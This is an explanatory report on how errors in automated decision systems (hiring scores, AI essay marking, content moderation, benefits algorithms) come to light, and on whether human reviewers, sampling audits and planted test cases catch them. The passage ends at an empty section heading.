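In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score applicants on how well they match a job advert. The group posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each role, a staff member applied to all ten with the same genuine CV. *Humanless Resources*, which the group published that July, describes the results.

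On Talenteria's ten-point scale, the legal CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same 28%. Testers also read out scripted answers in 16 video sessions with Talenteria's AI interviewer, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

These differences matter most near a cut-off. In a second round, the group set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal candidates scored below 6 while others passed, so getting an interview would have depended partly on luck. Talenteria then misapplied the rule. It left those two candidates unsorted, along with one who had scored 7 and should have got an interview. It rejected two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

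The testers also applied with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from a list of their previous jobs and the full text of the advert, according to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026). These CVs scored higher than the genuine ones on both platforms, even though they still had blanks in them, such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV usually scored 4.57, well above the best score for the genuine one.

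ChatGPT had seen the advert and could repeat its wording, and Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored in this way may score higher because more of its terms match. The result therefore doesn't show that the software prefers AI writing. A CV that a person had tailored just as closely would have made a fairer comparison. Even so, a missing degree should lower a CV's score.

The tests covered two CVs on free trial accounts. Talenteria said it had since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 ones, changed its scoring and let recruiters override scores. Manatal didn't respond. Talenteria also pointed out that human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently, and the tests included no recruiters for comparison. The tests measured inconsistency, not the share of good candidates the software wrongly rejects.

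The tests also don't show how often employers reject people without reading their applications. Talenteria says employers shouldn't base a decision on its scores alone. *Key findings*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports that employers tended to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact. That makes unread rejections possible, but the finding doesn't establish how common they are.

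### What the Workday case has established

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can obtain company records that outside testers can't. The best-known lawsuit in this field is against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that Workday's screening discriminates by race, age and disability. His age claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

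So far, the court has mostly decided who can sue and on what grounds. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other rejected applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this step a "low bar".

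HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two appeals courts had already taken. According to Appalach AI's *Workday AI Hiring Class Action*, the judge refused in March to dismiss the age discrimination claim on that basis, though she cut some claims under California and disability law. The case was still pending in late April, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026).

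None of these rulings found that the software gave older people lower scores. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers can switch the AI features off, so it also isn't established how many of Mobley's rejections came from software. Records of applicants' ages, scores and outcomes could help settle both points. Until the parties put such records before the court, the case provides only an allegation of error and no error rate.

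### A zero that should have been a six

Schools in Massachusetts receive preliminary results from the state's annual tests, the MCAS, and have a few weeks to report anything that looks wrong. In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that the district's assistant superintendent then looked at three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

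A technical fault led marking software used by Cognia, the state's contractor, to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or roughly one in 540. Cognia investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. The one-in-540 rate counts only the essays affected by this fault and excludes any others that the software marked badly.

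People were already checking some of the software's work. The Massachusetts education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that a human marker also reads 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8, and that both a person and the computer score every grade 10 essay. If the fault affected essays at random and people read only a tenth of them, they should have come across about 140 of the bad scores. But the department says it learned of the problem from the schools.

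One possible reason is that those 140 would have been scattered among some 75,000 checked essays, and markers often differ by a point anyway, so the overall rate of agreement would hardly have changed. A zero on an essay worth six should stand out, but only to someone who looks at the individual disagreements.

### How often Texas re-marks

Texas has people re-mark a larger share of its answers and publishes detailed results. In spring 2024 a computer program scored 9.69 million written answers in the state's reading and language tests, known as STAAR. Human markers rescored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the program's, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The program picked just under 10% of all answers for rescoring at random, another 16% because its confidence in the score was low, and about 2% because the answer was unusual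 in some way. The markers didn't see the program's score, so it couldn't influence them.

On short answers in the random sample, the computer and the human markers gave exactly the same score 87% of the time on average, compared with 85% for two human markers. This comparison slightly favours the computer, because the contractor had retuned the program using some of the same answers. Texas marks the ideas in an essay out of six, and the final human score for ideas matched the computer's only 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the grade. Most of the differences were one point.

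When school districts challenged the automated marking, a Texas judge pointed out that rescoring shows whether the computer and a person agreed but not which was right (quoted in the Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). The court upheld the state's approach.

The same article reports that schools asked for a human to rescore roughly 21,600 tests in 2025, and nearly 6,200 scores changed. That is more than a quarter of the rescored tests, or 0.2% of the 3 million reading tests that students took. Neither figure is the error rate, because schools choose which tests to send and pay $50 for each one that doesn't improve, and Texas never lowers a score on review.

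In the 2024 figures, human markers disagreed with the computer about the ideas in roughly half of the essays. If half of those disagreements favoured the student, a second reading would raise about a quarter of the scores even for essays picked at random. The statewide result is only slightly above that, so it could come largely from ordinary disagreement. The results for Dallas's third-graders are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. The district sent in about 450 tests, and scores rose on 85% of them. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten.

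Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had people re-mark the essays of students one point short of the next performance level, starting with its high-school exams. The Texas Education Agency announced the change in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, although state law didn't require it until the 2027–28 school year. People now check the essays for which one point matters most, but a student whom the computer wrongly marked down by four points may be too far below the next level to qualify.

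A larger correction in 2026 affected questions that ask for a typed word, number or phrase, and did not involve the essay-marking program. The Texas Tribune reported in September that about 27,200 students had gained credit on these questions. Experts reviewing the answers can accept some that the original rules did not, such as "ferst" for "first".

### What platforms report about removed posts

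The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they have removed or restricted something, and to send a record of each decision to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, of which 43% were fully automated. That share is a poor guide to social media because most entries come from Google Shopping, which reports hundreds of millions of delisted products a month (Maynard, *DSA statements of reasons*).

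TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals, according to company figures in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). For the previous six months, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (Mobile Marketing Reads) gives TikTok's figures as 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, with 97.6% of the automated removals accurate. If that accuracy rate is right, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in those six months without anyone reviewing them first.

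*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports that large platforms had to file in a common format, covering the second half of 2025. The reports give three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision, which is what TikTok's 97.6% figure measures, is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught.

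| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for users' content can all be true, although they look contradictory. If 10,800 of a million videos break the rules, and the system catches 16 of them and wrongly removes two or three others, its recall is 0.15%. Because nearly all the videos follow the rules and the system leaves them up, its accuracy is still 98.9%, which is higher than TikTok's.

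The platforms also calculate these figures themselves, using different rules. The law requires a breakdown by language, which could reveal a system that works badly in Estonian or Maltese. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave the figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Platforms also disagree about what counts as automated. In the database, TikTok labels 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram label none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X reports no automation for nearly all of its entries, even though it acted on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. A ranking of platforms by the share of decisions that no person reads would therefore partly reflect how they fill in the form.

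### Reversals after complaints

Users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA appeals* puts the share at 39.1% of the complaints that platforms decided in the second half of 2025. The higher figure doesn't show that moderation got worse, because it covers only the largest platforms, and Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving any outcomes. As with insurance denials, neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

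Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but its reversal rate depends partly on whether the platform cooperates. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its early rulings. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that users won some of these by default because the platform hadn't sent the content. Platforms still don't provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026.

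Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are better evidence when it reviews the content. According to its *German Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where they had left up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It also disagreed with 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods.

### Who was in a position to notice

Privacy International could see the inconsistent scores because its staff acted as both employer and applicant. Real applicants normally apply once and don't see their scores, so they have nothing to compare. The Lowell teacher had the essays and scores side by side, knew the pupils, and could report the problem before the results became final.

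She would have had less reason to query a six that should have been a zero, just as overpaid parents in Sweden had little reason to call. If a platform misses a scam advert, the people who see it may not recognise it as a scam.

Mandatory reporting doesn't depend on anyone feeling wronged, but the organisation that made the errors writes the report. Inaccurate reports are easier to catch if the organisation has to describe the same decisions twice. Trujillo and colleagues could spot the contradiction in Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram because the law requires both a database entry for each decision and a separate report of the totals.

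## Whether a human reviewer would catch the errors

If no one reads a pipeline's outputs, one remedy is to have someone like the Lowell teacher review each one before it takes effect. That improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, and people disagree about how often reviewers do.

### The case for restoring review

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career arguing that formulas predict better than experts, also gave the classic example of what a formula can miss. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. People who want to restore review think that ordinary files contain many facts of this kind, including the two identical payroll entries in the benefit case, and that a program can use only the facts its designers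 thought to include.

They also value discretion. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judges and welfare officers apply general policies to particular people, and that those policies often have vague or conflicting aims. An official with discretion can excuse the Australian job seeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon, which the cancellation software couldn't do.

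A person can also give reasons for a decision and answer for it. Someone who cares about this might want an official to decide even if the official were no more accurate than the computer. The EDPS also argues that a reviewer can step in before an output harms anyone, whereas an appeal comes afterwards.

Courts have relied on this reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion.

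### Green's case against

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly.

Rules against "solely" automated decisions can lead to human review in name only. Giving reviewers discretion to override the algorithm doesn't solve the problem either, in his view, because people are poor at telling which outputs to override. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Even "meaningful" review usually depends on explanations of the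 algorithm's output, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

Green also objects that human review makes bad systems look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. Green thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, show evidence that any human review works, and obtain public approval.

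This argument is convincing against using reviewers to excuse a bad system, but less so against adding a reviewer to a fairly good one. Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### Statistical and expert prediction

Psychologists studied whether people should override formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as who would do well in training or break parole. The rules nearly always did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 such studies and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of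 the studies, and the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person concerned. This counts against the idea that reviewers help because they know more. Meehl and two colleagues had already argued in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula treat too many cases as exceptions.

However, the researchers in these studies compared experts with methods whose accuracy they had measured against real outcomes. Nobody had measured the accuracy of Robodebt's income averaging this way. The findings are a reason to trust a well-tested formula, but not to trust a formula just because it runs on a computer.

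Formulas aren't always more accurate than people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk score and a recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25% of the cases where the judge saw it and about 30% of those where the judge didn't. The recommendations didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Following them automatically would probably have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble if released.

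Nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different bail decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range of possible results for the algorithm alone. For two of the three outcomes they studied, missed court dates and new violent crime, the whole range was worse than the judge's results.

### What people add to a machine's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, provides the largest body of evidence on combining people with AI. People with AI did better than people alone. On average, though, they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

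The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but when people were better alone, the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone by 0.46. The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement on two tasks from one set of experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
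| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, review has a built-in difficulty. Agencies often automate decisions because the system is more accurate than their staff, and reviewers tend to do harm in that situation.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the comparison. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although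 other features of those experiments may explain this. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so errors in the data may remain.

A person can lose accuracy by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it gained very little of its advantage.

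The more accurate a system is, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make and still improve accuracy. If the system is wrong at rate *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *s* of its correct outputs, she improves accuracy only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions fixes 500 and spoils 90, leaving 590 errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 were wrong, the same reviewer would fix 50 and spoil 99, leaving 149 errors, more than she started with.

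This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the reviewer reads only proposed benefit suspensions, the worst she can do is continue a payment that should have stopped. An agency might reasonably accept 99 such mistakes to keep 50 families from losing their rent money.

### Deference and discretion at work

How much reviewers defer to AI seems to depend heavily on the job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

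A field experiment at a selective American university found that admissions officers showed almost no deference to a model's scores. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similar models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of admission. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw one of the two scores at random for each of 19,545 applications. The models disagreed on 73% of the applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

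The experiment doesn't quite rule out a meaningful effect. The true effect could plausibly be as high as 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the higher score might have raised their chances by a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show that the officers made good decisions, since admissions have no agreed right answer. The officers had essays and recommendation letters as well as the score, and the university used the score to guide their attention rather than to recommend a decision. Both probably made it easier for the officers to disagree with the score.

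Earlier field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise show that people who depart from an algorithm's recommendations can help or harm those affected. In Allegheny County, when staff screened reports of child neglect, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

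*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and more deliberation made the results fairer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges frequently override AI recommendations and that some judges outperform the AI. A few reviewers may therefore be worth keeping even if the average reviewer does not improve on the AI's decisions.

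### The Commission's overseer experiment

The European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more for choosing people who had done well or repaid more.

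One group chose without AI. Another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet even when an AI clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, but on average those with AI earned no more than those without it.

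Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Both labels seem to describe part of what happened, because the professionals often rejected the advice, but it still changed whom they favoured. The professionals also had only the same six facts about each applicant as the AI. They couldn't gather more information by phoning a former employer or asking a question, which supporters of review care about.

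### Article 14 and the value of awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The companies must enable the overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

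Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, and the planned dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The provider has the duty to raise awareness of automation bias, but the organisation using the system sets the overseer's workload, training and targets. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation should share the provider's duty. They also worry that providers will treat a notice in the manual as enough to satisfy Article 14. They argue that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias, because the article demands effective oversight.

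Awareness alone looks like a weak remedy. In the flight simulation, students who heard an explanation of automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. In the overseer experiment, researchers warned professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. These warnings differ from the one in the Act, but the results suggest that a reviewer can know about a risk without knowing which output is wrong.

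Changing what reviewers see when they decide may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences, is designed to show physicians information about the AI's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded signal of confidence in each case. Its registry entry lists it as still recruiting, with a start date of January 2026 and 50 participants.

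The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrong approval isn't enough to show that an overseer was biased, since careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine how long each review took. Providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs, including correct ones.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only AI, so many pipelines whose output no person reads will fall outside it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that even SCHUFA's credit score probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. If they are right, a fixed rule like Robodebt's income averaging almost certainly wouldn't meet it either.

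### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the technology and the organisation responsible for it.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge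 had warned people do badly.

Green argues that oversight rules shift responsibility from senior officials and suppliers to frontline staff, and that this would be harmful even if the staff were good at catching errors. In a benefits office, for example, the record of a wrongly stopped payment might name the caseworker who approved the decision in ten seconds, but not the manager who expected 300 approvals an hour. This weakens one of the main arguments for review, because the person it makes answerable may be the wrong one.

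Fear of blame can also lead a reviewer to approve an output she doubts, because overriding a computer that later proves right would be hard to explain. Or she may reject good advice to show that she is thinking for herself. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an HR evaluator accepted roughly 14% fewer of its recommendations than workers whose reliance was hidden.

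### When review adds accuracy

A reviewer needs evidence that the system didn't use or that somebody else collected. HMRC's payroll check provided this because an employer's records could show that a claimant still worked in Britain. The investigators in Michigan often lacked such evidence. They had worked with some of the same averaged wages as MiDAS, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they had handled. More information can also make judgments worse, as it did for the experts who did worse after interviews. It helps most when it can settle a specific question, such as whether an employer filed the same wage twice.

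The reviewer also needs enough time for each case, so the caseload has to match the number of reviewers. This sometimes takes fewer staff than one might expect. If checking one family took 15 minutes, HMRC would have needed about 5,950 hours to check all 23,794 before suspending their payments, or about 14 full-time staff for the three months of the rollout. An insurer that denies hundreds of thousands of claims in two months has a much harder problem, and may have to reserve careful review for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

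Authority means being able to change an output without suffering for it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Even a reviewer with complete authority may approve unfair denials if her employer rewards them. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals from the overseer experiment said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

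Finally, reviewers need to learn whether their decisions were right. The same professionals complained that they never found out. Their wish for feedback doesn't prove that it works, but the space-capsule experiment provides some evidence, since students who had seen the aid fail early were much less likely to follow its later mistake. A benefits reviewer would need feedback on the payments she allowed as well as those she stopped. If she heard only about successful appeals against suspensions, she might learn to allow every payment.

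An organisation that can't provide these conditions would often do better to drop the reviewer and openly call the process automated. The people affected in Britain and the EU could then use their rights over solely automated decisions, including the right to have a person look at their case.

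## Checks that do not require reading every output

An organisation without reviewers still has to find out when its system is wrong. Reading everything may not stay possible for long. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models a reading workload that grows by a fixed percentage every year while the staff grows by a fixed amount. The workload always overtakes the staff. If the workload grows 30% a year and the staff doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the staff once delays this by about 2.6 years.

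Overloaded reviewers can also hide the problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so they catch 50 and miss 50. The volume then doubles, so the same reviewers have half as long for each output and catch only a quarter of the errors. They still catch 50, but now they miss 150. A manager who counts only caught errors sees no change. Naito hasn't calibrated the model on a real institution, but this part of it relies only on arithmetic.

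### How many outputs to read

In a sampling audit, people carefully read a random selection of outputs to estimate the error rate of all of them. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that one random output is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, reading 598 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that takes about 100 hours. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so 598 is enough whether an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year or 100 million.

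This assumes that the reader notices every error. In one of the flight simulations, people who had other work to do caught only 33% of the failures of steady automation. An auditor who did no better would need to read 1,815 outputs. The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Reader notices every error | Reader notices 33% of errors |
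|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 907 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,815 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,077 |

An auditor with no competing work should catch more than 33% of errors. An organisation can test this by slipping known errors into the sample and counting how many the auditor reports.

If the reader finds no errors in the sample, the "rule of three" gives a rough 95% upper limit for the error rate, which is 3 divided by the number of outputs read. For 300 outputs, the limit is about 1%, because if 1% of outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be only about 5%. An agency that makes a million decisions a year could therefore find no errors in a sample of 300 and still be making nearly 10,000 wrong decisions a year. If the reader notices only a third of errors, the limit rises to about 3%.

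The readers also need to check outputs against the right standard, since Australia's quality checkers would have approved unlawful cancellations that matched their guidance. A model judge could check far more outputs than people can, but a person would still have to read a sample of the outputs it approved.

### Small groups and adverse decisions

A random sample easily misses errors that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's million claims involve an employer who files the same wage twice, as in the invented benefit case, and the system gets all of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 598 claims has a 45% chance of including at least one of these errors, and a single error would probably look like an isolated mistake. Reading ten claims with duplicate payroll entries would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of checking that group.

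A good place to start checking is where the data work differently. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's travel matching had particularly affected people in Northern Ireland. Some had flown out from there but come home through Ireland, crossing a land border where no airline recorded their return. Sampling each part of the UK separately would have been more likely to reveal this early.

Decisions that hurt people also need a sample of their own, because there are usually few of them and each mistake does more harm. If an agency refuses 5% of claims, a random sample of 480 decisions will include about 24 refusals. If 10% of refusals are wrong, the auditors should find two or three errors, and their estimate of the error rate will be nearly useless, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A separate sample of 450 refusals would reduce the margin to less than three points.

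US states check unemployment insurance decisions by investigating random samples. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a sample of payments every week, for a total of at least 360 a year in the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in the others. States also sample 150 denials of each of three types, which concern the claimant's past earnings, how the job ended, and later conditions such as being available for work. Investigators reconstruct each case with evidence from claimants, employers and others, so they don't depend on the original file.

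*Workers Denied*, by the American workers' rights campaign group NELP, uses the separate samples to calculate that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over ten years. The programme has data on payments from 1988 but didn't begin sampling denials until August 2001, so for 13 years it could detect overpayments but not wrongful denials.

The denial figures are less reliable than the payment figures. In 2024 investigators completed about 98% of the cases in both groups, but they did not interview the claimant in about half of the denials, compared with 19% of the payments. They may have missed errors that only the claimant could have explained.

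The programme also covered Michigan while MiDAS was accusing people of fraud, but the automated findings continued for 22 months. It isn't clear whether investigators could have sampled those findings, because a new accusation about benefits from three years ago is neither a current payment nor an ordinary denial. If they couldn't, the sample could not have revealed errors in the findings.

### Planted cases and independent data

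A tester who invents a case knows the right answer in advance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of 20 invented people. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) describes the preliminary results. The federal marketplace approved all four applications for late 2024, which included Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. It asked for documents in some cases, but GAO sent none and still got cover. In September 2025, 18 of the 20 had insurance for that year, with subsidies totalling more than $10,000 a month.

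GAO acknowledges that twenty invented applicants can't provide an error rate for millions of real ones. Invented applicants also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. GAO was looking for wrongful approvals, so its test couldn't show whether the marketplace was turning away eligible people.

An agency can plant cases of both kinds. One invented student with $13,000 of summer earnings and correct fortnightly declarations would have been enough to expose Robodebt's averaging, because the right debt was zero. An agency that ran such cases every night would know by morning if an update had broken something the cases covered. It would have to keep the invented people out of its real payments and statistics.

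Comparing outputs with an independent data source can catch errors nobody anticipated. HMRC's payroll check, for example, cleared people whom the travel records had wrongly flagged. But it couldn't help the self-employed, who aren't on a payroll, and it was weaker evidence for company directors. HMRC has since added sea and rail crossings to the flight data, which should help some people the payroll check misses.

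This check is also the easiest to misuse. Robodebt, HMRC's travel matching and the invented benefit case all compared two sources of data, and they did harm because a mismatch led straight to a debt or a stopped payment. A mismatch may mean that either record is wrong, or that both are right and measure different things. GAO found nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers that people had used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2024. But the marketplace allows duplicates so that the real owner of a number can still enrol after identity theft or a typing error. A program that cancelled every duplicate would take insurance away from some of those owners.

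### Limits on volume

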